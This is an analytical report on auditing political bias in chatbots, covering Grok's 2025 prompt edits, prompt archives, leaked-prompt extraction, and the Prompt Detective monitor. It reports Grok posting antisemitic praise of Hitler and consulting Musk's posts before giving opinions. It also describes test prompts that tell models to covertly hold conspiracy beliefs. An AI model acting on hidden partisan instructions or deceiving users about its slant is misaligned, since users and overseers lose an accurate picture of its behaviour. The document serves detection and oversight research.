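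News outlets disagree about whether Grok's answers on social issues changed. The better reading is that they moved to the left. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), which reproduces the Times's own wording, reports that the answers to about a third of the questions "moved to the left". heise online agrees and adds that the gap between topics widened. The Decoder wrote that Grok "still leaned left" on social issues, and eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that the answers "often stay to the left". Both phrases suggest no change, but they could still be accurate if answers that started on the left moved further left.

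heise online gives the clearest account of the leftward swing around 8 July. It reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts shifted the answers significantly to the left, and that this was reversed days later. xAI had deleted the "politically incorrect" line on the night of 8 July, so that deletion is probably the update. The Decoder does not mention a swing, but its example about genders is consistent with one. Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes pulled Grok back toward neutrality after the July updates had moved it right. It gives no dates, so this could be the same swing or a separate one after 11 July. heise online's account is more specific and deserves more weight.

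Grok's answer went from "potentially infinite" genders to only two under the 11 July prompt, but the earlier answer came from a prompt that had produced unusually left-wing answers. Some of the change may therefore be a return to where Grok had been on 6 July. Comparing the 11 July prompt with the May prompt would better measure how far xAI's edits had moved Grok over the whole period.

The same edits moved some answers right and others left, possibly because telling Grok to be independent and to care less about giving offence made it hedge less. If training had given the model fairly liberal views on abortion and discrimination, less hedging would have revealed them. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would fit Musk's complaint in July that he could not fix Grok through the system prompt. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that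 Grok is "not that easy to control".

Another test suggests that Grok's politics vary a lot by subject. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in 20 role-play scenarios on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Grok's average was −7.8, but its scores varied nearly four times as widely as those of most other models, so the average was not reliably different from zero. The balance of right and left in a replay of Grok therefore depends on which questions are asked. A list with more questions about abortion and fewer about taxes could have given the Times a smaller majority of rightward moves, or no majority.

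### How the Times scored the answers

None of these summaries describes how the Times scored the answers, how many it collected for each question, or how large a change had to be to count as a move. eWeek refers to "thousands of responses", and WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) to "thousands of answers". Two thousand answers spread evenly over 41 questions and five dated prompts would be about ten per question and prompt, but the real number could be much higher.

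Survey questions like these can be scored with an established method. Downey's *Measuring the Overton Window* uses about 120 questions from NORC's General Social Survey and counts a response as conservative if people who call themselves conservative choose it more often than others do. An auditor could then record the share of Grok's answers to each question that are conservative. By this measure, a move to the right means that Grok's answers became more like those of conservative Americans, not that they became more or less accurate.

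The threshold for counting a question as moved matters even more than the scoring. If Grok were evenly split on every question and did not change, and the auditor drew ten answers per question under each prompt, the two counts of conservative answers would still differ on about 82 percent of the questions. If any difference counted as a move, about 34 of the 41 questions would appear to have moved, around half in each direction. Real models are usually more consistent, so the problem would be smaller in practice. Still, the number of moves means little unless the Times set a threshold that chance would rarely cross.

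Refusals also complicate the comparison. On political violence, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt but answered under the 6 July prompt, so whether this counts as a move to the right depends on how the Times treated the refusal. The prompt seems to have changed whether Grok answered as well as which side it took.

### Which model answered

The summaries mention Grok's API but do not name the model behind it. This matters because xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, between the 8 July and 11 July prompts.

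If the Times ran every prompt on one model, the differences between dates come from the prompts. The results show how that model responds to xAI's edits, but its answers may not be exactly what people on X saw. If the Times used Grok 3, the results for 11 July show how the old model would have answered under instructions that xAI may have used only with the new one.

If the Times instead paired each prompt with the model in use at the time, only some of the comparisons isolate the effect of the prompt. The answer about political violence changed between May and 6 July, before the switch to Grok 4, so the prompt would still be the best explanation if Grok 3 itself had not changed. But the gender answers and the main comparison, between May and 11 July, span the launch, so those differences could reflect the new weights as much as the new instructions. xAI had also said that it was preparing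 a fix to Grok 4 itself, so the weights could have changed again after 11 July.

Different releases of Grok can behave differently. In Timoneda's scripted conversations about abortion, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its first answers. Grok 4.3 took a position straight away with 34 percent of strongly liberal users. If Grok 4 was also more willing than Grok 3 to take a position, switching models halfway through a test could change the results on abortion even if the prompt stayed the same.

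The Decoder says reporters applied historical prompts to recreate older behaviour, so they probably used a single model rather than a series of them. The Times also put the questions to "Unprompted Grok", a business product without these instructions, which gave much more neutral answers. Outsiders can no longer check the result for Grok 3 because, as Timoneda notes, nobody can query that model any more.

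### Did Grok move right overall?

The published results give proportions without exact counts. To see how strong the evidence for an overall move to the right might be, suppose that 22 of the 41 answers moved right, 14 moved left and 5 did not change. These illustrative figures fit the published "more than half" and "about a third".

The sign test is the simplest way to check whether such a split could be due to chance. It leaves out the five unchanged questions and considers only the 36 that moved. If xAI's edits had no general tendency, each of these would be as likely to move left as right, and we would expect about 18 moves in each direction. A split at least as lopsided as 22 to 14, in either direction, would still come up about 24 percent of the time. This is a two-sided p-value of about 0.24, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 36 moves, the split would have to be at least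 25 to 11 to fall below that threshold.

The real counts could be stronger evidence. A split of 25 to 13, with three unchanged, would also fit the Times's description, and its p-value is about 0.07. Even so, the proportions alone are weak evidence that the edits pushed Grok's political answers to the right in general.

The sign test checks only whether the answers tended to shift in one direction, not whether individual answers changed. Suppose Grok gave the number of genders as two in none of 50 runs under one prompt and in all 50 under another. That answer would clearly have changed. But even if all 36 answers changed as clearly, 22 to the right and 14 to the left, the p-value would still be 0.24. To find out whether a particular answer changed, the auditor has to compare repeated answers to that question under each prompt.

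The p-value is also irrelevant to someone who cares only about these 41 questions. If 22 of them really moved right and 14 moved left, no test is needed to show that more moved right. The sign test matters for generalising from this sample to political questions as a whole.

The test ignores the size of each move, so 22 large moves to the right count the same as 22 tiny ones. It also assumes that the questions move independently, but the Times found that questions on the same topic tended to move the same way. Ten questions about government spending that all move right are therefore not ten separate pieces of evidence. The evidence for a general shift is weaker than the p-value suggests, although the evidence for a rightward shift on government and the economy could be strong. An average over all the questions would understate that shift, because the leftward moves on social issues would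 partly cancel it out.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay recreates the instructions, but a good deal else shaped what Grok posted on X in July 2025.

Live search makes old answers hard to reproduce. In tests by the news agency AFP, carried by SpaceDaily, Grok 4 read Musk's posts on X before giving a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, it looked at the polls and then at Musk's posts. It found no mention of the election in his latest posts, but its answer still included a warning that the Democratic candidate's proposals could conflict with "Elon's vision". In most cases it did not refer to Musk. A replay without search would miss this behaviour, and one with search would use a later version of the web, including news stories about Grok's political answers. To reproduce the results Grok found in July, an auditor would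 need to have saved them at the time.

A survey question sent through the API has no X thread around it, so the model has almost nothing to match when the prompt tells it to match a post's tone and context. xAI partly blamed that instruction for the posts of 8 July. An auditor could add it to the prompt, ask all 41 NORC questions, and find no sign of the behaviour that made xAI switch the bot off. xAI's own check was better suited to the problem because it reran the actual posts and threads. Outsiders could rebuild some of the public threads, but nobody has published such a test.

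The wording of survey questions is a related limit. Chalkidis found a gap between templated and natural prompts, but it was smaller when Grok 4.3 answered questions about Israel and Palestine. The effect of wording therefore varies by subject, and a shift measured on NORC's questions may be larger or smaller than the one users saw.

Finally, a replay can only use published text. Kröger and Barkett could not test the instruction behind the "white genocide" replies in May because xAI never released it. The published files may also be incomplete. xAI's GitHub page, now named SpaceXAI, describes them as prompts for both the Grok chat assistant and the bot on X, so an auditor has to pick the right one. The files are mostly written in Jinja, a template format in which software fills in blanks when the product runs, so the auditor also has to guess what went into those blanks.

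The 8 July prompt shows how misleading the gaps can be. The bot on X praised Hitler that day while running old instructions that were missing from the published file. But when the Times replayed the 8 July prompt, the answers were well to the left of those from the previous prompt.

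## Checking whether a published prompt is the one in use

Outsiders run a prompt replay on the text the company published, so the result depends on whether that text is complete and faithful. It is complete if it contains everything the operator places before the user's message, and faithful if it matches what the product was running on the date in question. Last month's full prompt may no longer be faithful, and a current file that omits the web search instructions is incomplete even if every line in it is in use.

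Incomplete text and late publication distort a replay in different ways. If the company left out the same block of text on both dates, the replay may still measure the edit fairly well, because the omission affects both sides of the comparison. But if the company edited only the missing block, the two published files are identical, so the replay shows no effect and the auditor wrongly rules out the prompt. If the company publishes an edit late, the auditor measures a real effect but assigns it to the wrong week. This matters a great deal if new weights arrived in between, as they did with Grok 4 in July 2025.

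### The gaps in xAI's repository

xAI's own explanation of the antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025 is the best evidence that its repository was incomplete, since the company blamed instructions that it had never put there. This misled even careful readers. The day after Grok 4's launch, Willison read the published file and gave the lines about biased media and "politically incorrect" claims as his best guess at the cause. On 12 July he had to add an update with xAI's explanation. He had used the repository as xAI intended, and it led him to the wrong lines.

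Willison attributed the gap to xAI updating the repository by hand, which he called "clearly not adequate for the job". He wanted each new prompt to appear on GitHub automatically when xAI deployed it. That would fix most delays, but it might not have caught the 7 July instructions. xAI said these came from a code update upstream of the bot, and a tool that copies the prompt file would miss any text that other code adds later.

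The record is better for edits that xAI announced. On 15 July the company published its changes to the Grok 4 prompt when it announced them, and it later added the words "even when asked" to the line that told Grok not to search for information about itself. The repository is therefore a reasonable record of the edits xAI wanted people to see in mid-2025, but it is unreliable for accidental ones.

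Even accurate copies of Grok's prompt can leave things out. Willison saved a copy of the Grok 4 prompt from 11 July on GitHub under the user name simonw (2025). A reader pointed out in a comment that it was missing the specifications of Grok's tools, which describe what each tool does and how to call it. These could affect political answers, because Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion.

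By September 2026 the repository was no longer a guide to the current product. According to its GitHub page, SpaceXAI last updated the prompt files on 18 November 2025, although it updated its coding agent and the code behind X's feed on 10 September 2026. It is much more likely that the company stopped publishing changes to Grok's instructions than that it made none for almost ten months, since it changed them five times between 6 and 15 July 2025 and has since released new models. An auditor can use the files to study 2025, but not to explain a shift in 2026.

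### Anthropic's archive

Anthropic keeps the most useful public record of its system prompts. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) describes an archive that goes back to Claude 3 in July 2024, and calls Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. xAI also publishes prompts, though its repository had by then gone five months without an update. Willison used Claude Code to turn Anthropic's archive into a version history, so anyone can see which lines Anthropic added or deleted between two dates.

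Between Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 4.7, released in April, Anthropic added a passage to the system prompt that lets Claude decline to give a one-word answer to a complex or contested question. Willison, who found the change, reads it as a defence against people who force a yes or no out of a chatbot and post the screenshot. It could also make Claude refuse more often on political quizzes that ask for a single letter, and an auditor who scored refusals as 5 would then see Claude's score move toward the centre.

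Anthropic also removed a statement that Donald Trump is the current president. Opus 4.6 had needed it because its training data ended too early. Without it, the model relied on outdated information and its knowledge that Trump had falsely claimed to win in 2020, and denied that he was president. Opus 4.7 was trained on more recent data and did not need the line. If an auditor replayed the Opus 4.7 prompt on Opus 4.6, the denials would probably come back. Companies write prompts to suit particular weights, so replaying a prompt on a different model can produce answers that users of neither product received.

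Edits to the prompt of a single model are easier to interpret. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of its page for that model, contains three dated prompts, all in English. The passage on political even-handedness grew each time:

| Date (2026) | Instructions about politicians and voting |
|---|---|
| 24 July | No specific rules; Claude may decline to share opinions on contested political topics |
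| 30 October | Claude gives every side the same effort and tone, does not volunteer arguments for or against a politician, and does not point users to a candidate because of their party or ideology |
| 9 November | The October rules on politicians remain; Claude also helps people decide how to vote and may name a candidate who fits their views, but not a party, and does not fill out a ballot |

The October version appeared four days before the US midterm elections. Anyone who asked Opus 5 for voting advice on 29 October and again on 10 November could have received noticeably different help without any retraining. An auditor can replay all three dated prompts on the same model through the API, where Anthropic's edits to the app prompt do not apply. However, the replay would measure only the combined effect of the changes in each edit. In October Anthropic also added guidance on children's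 medicines and told Claude to write more plainly, and either the political guidance or the instruction to write plainly could change how an answer about a candidate reads.

The archive also has gaps, some of which Anthropic now admits. According to its index page in late November 2026, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions. A copy of the page from late October lacks this explanation, so until then a reader could easily have assumed that the published text covered every chat.

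In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found another gap. Anthropic had dropped its rules for ending an abusive conversation from the published prompt of Claude Fable 5.1, but the assistant could still describe such rules in detail. When Willison asked where they came from, it answered that separate blocks of text follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on, including blocks for memory, past chats, web search and citations. The model's account of its own setup is weaker evidence than a document from Anthropic, but it fits the company's later statement. Anthropic also does not publish its tool descriptions or the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its product for office work.

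For political questions, the web search gap matters most. People who ask about an election or a new law often need current information, so their chats are the most likely to run on an unpublished version of the prompt.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI, Google and Meta do not publish the prompts of their chat assistants, if Willison's description is still accurate. OpenAI does release some of the instructions for its coding tool, Codex. Willison quotes one that forbids the model to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are relevant. These instructions are of little help in studying ChatGPT's answers about immigration because they were written for a different product.

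Outsiders fill the gap by getting the assistants to print their instructions. The unofficial collection *System Prompts Leaks* includes texts attributed to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Unlike an official file, an extracted prompt comes from the running product. But the person who extracted it may have missed parts of it, and the model may have altered the wording. Its date is the date of extraction, which could be weeks after the company made the edit.

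The prompt a model gives when asked is more credible if repeated requests produce the same text. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for its prompt in several different ways and got the same text each time. A model would be unlikely to invent identical instructions each time. The text that Grok gave Tufekci in May 2025 had not been confirmed in this way, so Platformer was right to distrust it.

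The same trick can confirm an official file, but it fails in some products. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, then the most expensive version of Grok, asked for the system prompt and was told only that Grok could not show it. Willison first took this for deliberate secrecy, then suggested that it might be a display fault. He also suggested that Grok Heavy might be finding the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search and printing that. If so, the output would match xAI's published file even if Grok Heavy was running on a different prompt.

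An auditor can check whether a published prompt is in use by testing for behaviour that only its text would explain. Willison did this almost by accident. In one example in the Fable 5.1 prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a running blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl with a comet's tail instead. When Willison typed in the parent's request, he got the same axolotl in nearly the same words, so that passage was almost certainly live that day. The test does not show that the rest of the file was in use, though, and a political instruction rarely produces such easily recognised output.

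### Prompt Detective

Prompt Detective is a method for detecting less obvious traces by comparing large numbers of answers. Levin and colleagues published it in 2025 to help a company find out whether another service had copied its secret system prompt. Outsiders can use it because it needs only the answers. To check a published prompt, an auditor would collect one set of answers from the live assistant and another from the same model through the API, with the published text as its system prompt. Kröger and Barkett adapted this test for comparing prompts. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding) and measures the cosine similarity between the averages of the two sets. The permutation test then gives a p-value, the share of random reshuffles that leave the two groups at least as dissimilar as the original sets.

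Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of numbers. For lists a and b it is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and lower values mean that they point further apart.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an auditor asks one question, "Should the government cap rents?", four times in each setting. The first number in each pair measures how much the answer discusses protecting tenants, and the second how much it discusses the rights of owners. (In a real embedding the individual numbers have no such clear meaning.)

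| Answer | Live assistant | Published prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 1) | (6, 5) |
| 2 | (8, 2) | (5, 6) |
| 3 | (9, 2) | (7, 4) |
| 4 | (8, 1) | (6, 5) |
| Average | (8.5, 1.5) | (6, 5) |

The similarity of the averages is (8.5 × 6 + 1.5 × 5) / (8.63 × 7.81), or about 0.868. This means little on its own, because 0.868 might be normal for eight answers from one unchanged assistant.

Eight answers can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. If the auditor swaps the live assistant's second answer with the third answer from the published prompt, the similarity rises to 0.926. Most other splits mix the answers more thoroughly and bring it closer to 1. Only the original split and the same split with the groups exchanged give a similarity as low as 0.868, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. The auditor concludes that the live assistant is not simply the API model with the published prompt.

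Three answers in each setting would have been too few. There are only 20 ways to divide six answers between the two settings, three to each, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, however different the answers are. The number of possible splits grows quickly as answers are added, so in practice the software tries a random sample of them.

A high p-value does not show that the prompts are the same, because the test can miss a small difference if there are too few answers. The algorithm therefore returns "Insufficient evidence" in this case. The test also compares averages over all the questions. If an edit made answers about taxes more conservative and answers about abortion more liberal, as xAI's edits seem to have done in the Times test, the two shifts might partly cancel out. Running the test separately for each topic would reduce that risk.

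### A monitor for ideological edits

Kröger and Barkett turned Prompt Detective into a monitor. The auditor collects a baseline batch of answers, asks the same questions again later, and raises an alarm if the answers differ. The paper simulates this with two batches collected back to back, with the system prompt edited for the second. Control pairs used the same system prompt for both batches.

A typical religious edit told the model that it was a Christian, Muslim, atheist or follower of one of 17 other worldviews. The political edits were harder to spot. They had the model quietly believe in one of 20 controversies or conspiracy theories, such as Pizzagate, and often told it not to mention the belief openly. The test questions covered general subjects, such as economic inequality and the balance between public safety and personal freedom, and never asked about the theory itself.

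| Type of edit | Model | Edits detected | Controls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Grok 4 prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

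Across the six experiments with short prompts, the monitor missed 10 of 417 edits and flagged 5 of 183 controls. The false alarm rate of about 3 percent is consistent with the 5 percent threshold. The monitor caught almost all of the conspiracy edits when the questions were about something else, which is impressive because a company that wanted to steer an assistant quietly would probably write similar instructions.

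However, the controls make the result look better than it would be in practice. Both batches in every control used exactly the same prompt, so no control tested a harmless edit, such as a new product name or a request for shorter answers. Companies often make such edits. In its November prompt for Opus 5, for example, Anthropic updated the list of Claude models as well as the rules on voting. Because the method can react even to typing errors, many of the alarms in a live product could come from harmless edits, which the 3 percent figure does not cover.

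The Grok 4 test is the closest to a real product, but all 37 detections came from one rewrite of the prompt. Kröger and Barkett added a line that put "traditional values" and Judeo-Christian ethics first, and changed several other lines to favour limited government and faith. There were no misses in the 37 trials, but the true miss rate for that rewrite could still be as high as about 8 percent. With only 13 controls, the false alarm rate could be as high as about 21 percent.

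The choice of baseline also affects what the monitor can detect. The "neutral" version of the Grok 4 prompt already contained xAI's instructions to assume that the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. If an auditor had started monitoring Grok with that prompt in place, the prompt's effects would have been part of the baseline, and the monitor would have raised an alarm if xAI had later removed the lines.

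### What an alarm can and cannot identify

Kröger and Barkett assume a fixed language model, so they can attribute a difference in answers to the prompt. They can ensure this in a laboratory by changing only the prompt, but nobody outside the company can be sure that the model behind a consumer app has stayed the same. New weights, a different search index, an output filter or a switch to a smaller model at busy times could all be flagged in the same way as a prompt change. The paper lists further training and retrieval from outside documents among the other ways to steer a model, and leaves them for future work.

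On a live assistant, the monitor can show that something changed around a certain date. A matching entry in a prompt archive makes a prompt edit the most likely cause, especially if the new lines concern the topic on which the answers shifted. An alarm without a new entry could mean an unpublished prompt edit, retraining, or a change elsewhere in the product. xAI's repository has been frozen since November 2025, so every alarm about Grok in 2026 would come without a new entry.

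An auditor can check a published prompt by giving it to the model through the API and comparing the answers with the live assistant's. Testing Claude this way would require turning web search off, because Anthropic's published text does not apply to chats that use web search. If the answers differ, the published file could be incomplete or out of date, the app could be running different weights, or the API could be adding its own instructions. Agreement is more informative, because if hundreds of answers look alike, the prompt and weights are very unlikely to differ in a way that matters for those questions. Nobody appears to have published such a check of xAI's or Anthropic's files.

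### Testing again every week

A monitor that runs repeatedly will eventually raise a false alarm. If an auditor tests an unchanged assistant once a week at the 5 percent threshold, the expected number of false alarms in a year is 52 × 0.05, or 2.6, and the chance of at least one is about 93 percent. An auditor who follows ten political topics separately should expect 26 a year. Kröger and Barkett mention this problem but do not test a solution, because their simulation has only one step.

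The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 0.05 by 52 gives about 0.001, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5 percent. But a stricter threshold requires more answers. In the rent example, eight answers could not produce a p-value below 0.029, so the test would never detect a change to the prompt.

It may take less work to keep the 5 percent threshold and, after each alarm, collect fresh answers and test again. Chance alone would set off both tests about once in 400 weeks. The second test also needs a new baseline, and the auditor cannot ask last month's assistant more questions, so it is a good idea to collect a baseline twice as large as the first test needs and keep half in reserve.

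The auditor also has to decide which earlier answers to compare each new batch with. Comparing every batch with the first one can cause a string of false alarms if the first batch was unusual, and those alarms can look like independent evidence. If the auditor compares each batch with the previous week's, a company that changes its assistant a little at a time may never trigger an alarm. Running both comparisons covers more cases but requires correcting for more tests.

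### A disclosed prompt as evidence for the US government

The US government has a stake in this because it buys AI systems. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets truthfulness and ideological neutrality as the two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under the neutrality principle, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

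The order directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and purchasing, to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing "the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". It also directs OMB to avoid requiring vendors to hand over weights where practicable.

OMB issued that guidance in December 2025 as memo M-26-04. According to ExecutiveGov, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, information from model, system or data cards, user resources, and a way for users to give feedback. They may also ask about training, evaluations, the controls available to the customer, and changes by third parties. The system prompt is not among the minimum items, so an agency that wants it may have to ask for it. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter* (2026) is one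 sign that departments have begun to apply the memo to their own contracts.

If a vendor discloses its prompt, an agency can check it for partisan instructions. For example, anyone who had seen the February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would have known at once that something was wrong. A vendor that vouches for a prompt also takes on some risk if the disclosure turns out to be false.

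A neutral prompt does not prove that an assistant is neutral. The lean may come from training, and the order steers agencies away from demanding the weights. The vendor may also have disclosed the prompt of its consumer app when the agency is buying something else, such as API access with instructions that the agency or a contractor will write. The order's sentence on disclosure does not require a dated history or evidence that the disclosed text is in use. xAI could have handed over its published file in good faith on 8 July 2025, and the file would not have contained the instructions the company later blamed for the posts praising Hitler.

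The order makes an exception for judgments that users can readily see, so a company could argue that publishing a partisan instruction makes it acceptable. The order's wording does not settle whether a file on GitHub counts as readily accessible to a civil servant using a chatbot.

Evaluations, which the order also accepts, are better evidence of how an assistant answers, provided the vendor asks each question many times. As Lawfare points out, language models produce different outputs from the same prompt, which makes a neutrality standard hard to enforce. An agency could combine both kinds of evidence by having the vendor supply the exact prompt of the product it is buying and give notice of every edit, then running its own tests before and after each one. It has more leverage than an outside researcher because it can put these terms in the contract, but that leverage shrinks when it buys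 through a reseller. In guidance quoted by Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025), OMB warns that what an agency can learn or get changed will then depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

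## Asking the model without its system prompt

An auditor who cannot obtain an assistant's system prompt, or does not trust the published copy, can question the model without one. In a bare API call, the caller sends the question through the API with no system prompt.

### What the gap measures

A bare call estimates Y(W, ∅), how the model answers without the product's instructions, where ∅ is an empty system prompt. Suppose a live assistant averages 3.5 on the 0-to-10 scale and the bare model averages 6. The 2.5-point gap is the combined effect of the system prompt and everything else in the product, including search, filters and any unpublished instructions.

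A third measurement can split the gap. If the auditor sends the published prompt through the API and gets an average of 4.5, the published text accounts for 1.5 points and the rest of the product for 1 point. With P for the live assistant's average and S for the published prompt:

P − Y(W, ∅) = [P − Y(W, S)] + [Y(W, S) − Y(W, ∅)]

This assumes that the API and the app run the same weights. If they don't, the first bracket includes the effect of the different weights as well as the effects of search and the filters.

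A gap measured on one day cannot explain a shift, because the assistant may have answered 2.5 points to the right of the bare model for a year. The auditor needs answers from the bare model from before and after the suspected change. If the live assistant moved and the bare model did not, the cause is probably the prompt or another part of the product. If both moved, retraining becomes more likely.

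### Grok without xAI's instructions

The New York Times made this comparison in its 2025 test by including "Unprompted Grok", the business version that runs without xAI's public instructions. Unprompted Grok's answers were much more neutral, and The Decoder reports that they resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

The Decoder gives no scores, so "much more neutral" could describe several results. Without its system prompt, Grok may have taken a middle position on most questions, declined to answer more often, or given left-wing and right-wing answers that cancelled out. A resemblance to ChatGPT and Gemini does not show that Grok was neutral, because Törnberg and Schimmel found that all six models they tested without a system prompt leaned left. Grok may therefore be typical of language models without being in the middle of American opinion.

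The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant comes from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison is decent evidence that xAI's instructions moved Grok's answers, and better evidence than the timing of the edits, because the reporters asked both versions the same questions. But it isolates the effect of the prompt only if both versions used the same weights and had the same access to search, and The Decoder does not say whether they did. The comparison also cannot show that the choices were deliberate, because an instruction added by accident, as xAI says happened on 7 July, would produce the same kind of gap.

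The result may not hold for later versions of Grok. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a paper mainly from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between pairs of proposals for US government policy, drawn from a list of 136. They then placed each model on a line from Democratic politicians at the negative end to Republican ones at the positive end. The system prompt contained only formatting instructions, so xAI's political instructions were absent.

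| Model or politician | Position |
|---|---|
| Joe Biden | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | +3.0 |
| Mitt Romney | +9.5 |

In this test, Grok 4.3 was far to the right of GPT-5.5 without xAI's public prompt. The distance between Grok and Romney does not mean much, because the politicians' positions are estimates based on choices that another language model simulated. The order of the three models is more trustworthy, since all of them answered the same kind of questions. The public Grok was more conservative than its rivals in 2025, whatever the cause, and by 2026 some of the difference seems to have been in the weights.

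### Claude with and without its even-handedness instructions

Phan and colleagues also ran a controlled test on Claude Opus 4.7 to find out whether a system prompt could make a model treat the two sides of politics alike, or whether that took further training.

They matched 50 subjects that the left favours with 50 counterparts on the right, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. For each subject, they asked the model to explain how good, how bad, how right and how wrong it was, wording each of these four requests in five ways. This produced 1,000 pairs of requests and 2,000 responses, which GPT-5.5 scored on two measures.

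For sentiment consistency, the judge compares the rhetoric of both responses in a pair, using a list of 38 techniques such as loaded words, selective sourcing and caveats that appear on one side only. It gives the pair 0 for no bias, 1 for slight bias or 2 for frequent bias. Phan and colleagues average these scores and convert the result to a percentage, where higher means more even treatment. In one example of uneven treatment, GPT-5.5 produced a ten-point list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique of particular laws and movements.

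For helpfulness consistency, the judge reads each response on its own and scores how fully it does what the user asked. Refusals, heavy hedging, moralising and long counterarguments all lower the score. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure consistency directly, since a model that refused every request would be perfectly consistent but score zero.

A model needs to do well on both measures because it can score high on either one through bad behavior. If it hedges on everything, its paired responses will sound alike, so sentiment consistency will be high but helpfulness will be low. If it does whatever the user asks without reservation, helpfulness will be high but sentiment consistency will be low.

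Phan and colleagues ran Claude through the API without a prompt and then again with Anthropic's public instructions on political even-handedness:

| Measure | Bare API call | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 39.3% | 50.8% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 64.3% | 52.4% |
| Average of the two | 51.8% | 51.6% |

The prompt had a sizeable effect on both measures, but an auditor who looked only at their average would conclude that it had no effect. If each step on the judge's scale is worth 50 percentage points, the rise in sentiment consistency amounts to a net 230 one-step improvements over 1,000 pairs, and the fall in helpfulness to 476 one-step declines over 2,000 responses. Most of the fall came from responses that dropped from fully to partially helpful.

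The wording of the prompt explains much of this. Anthropic tells Claude to end any persuasive piece with opposing perspectives or disputes over the facts. Two essays that both end with the other side will sound more alike, which raises sentiment consistency. However, the helpfulness judge lowers a response's score if it discusses opposing perspectives at length. Some of the fall in helpfulness therefore comes from Claude following the prompt as intended, and whether users are worse off depends on whether they wanted the other side.

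Phan and colleagues conclude that prompting alone does not remove covert bias, and claim that the system prompt cannot match their training method "at any setting". They tested one set of instructions on one model, and another prompt might do better. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that these instructions made the model more balanced and less helpful by about the same amount.

The prompted condition, labeled "Web Interface", differs greatly from the Claude app. It uses only the even-handedness section of the published prompt, with "Claude should" changed to "You should", and leaves out everything else, including web search. The test therefore measures the effect of one passage on fixed weights and provides little evidence of how much the bare model differs from what app users receive.

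Neither measure captures opinions. A model could argue equally well for gun control and for gun rights, score 100 percent on both measures, and still pick the Democratic proposal every time it had to choose. The policy-choice test would detect that, but Phan and colleagues do not report it for Claude with the even-handedness instructions, so their results don't show whether the instructions moved Claude's opinions left, right or not at all.

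Other choices in the test matter as much as the system prompt. Without a system prompt, Claude's helpfulness score was 89.6 percent when the request began "Argue that" and 38.4 percent when it ended "Don't hold back!". Replacing GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge of the same responses lowered the overall score from 64.3 to 45.1 percent, a bigger drop than the one the system prompt caused. The comparison in the table is sound because both columns used the same questions and judge. If the columns came from different studies, an auditor could easily mistake a difference in test methods for a shift in the model.

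### Published scores that mix the two conditions

AI companies publish political bias scores of their own, and these do not treat the system prompt in a uniform way. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported results for six models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six, also acted as the judge and scored whether the two responses in each pair had similar depth, engagement and evidence. Anthropic included system prompts "where publicly available", so some models ran with their product's instructions and others without:

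| Model | System prompt in the test | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI's published prompt | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude app's prompt | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude app's prompt | 94% |
| GPT-5 | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta's published prompt | 66% |

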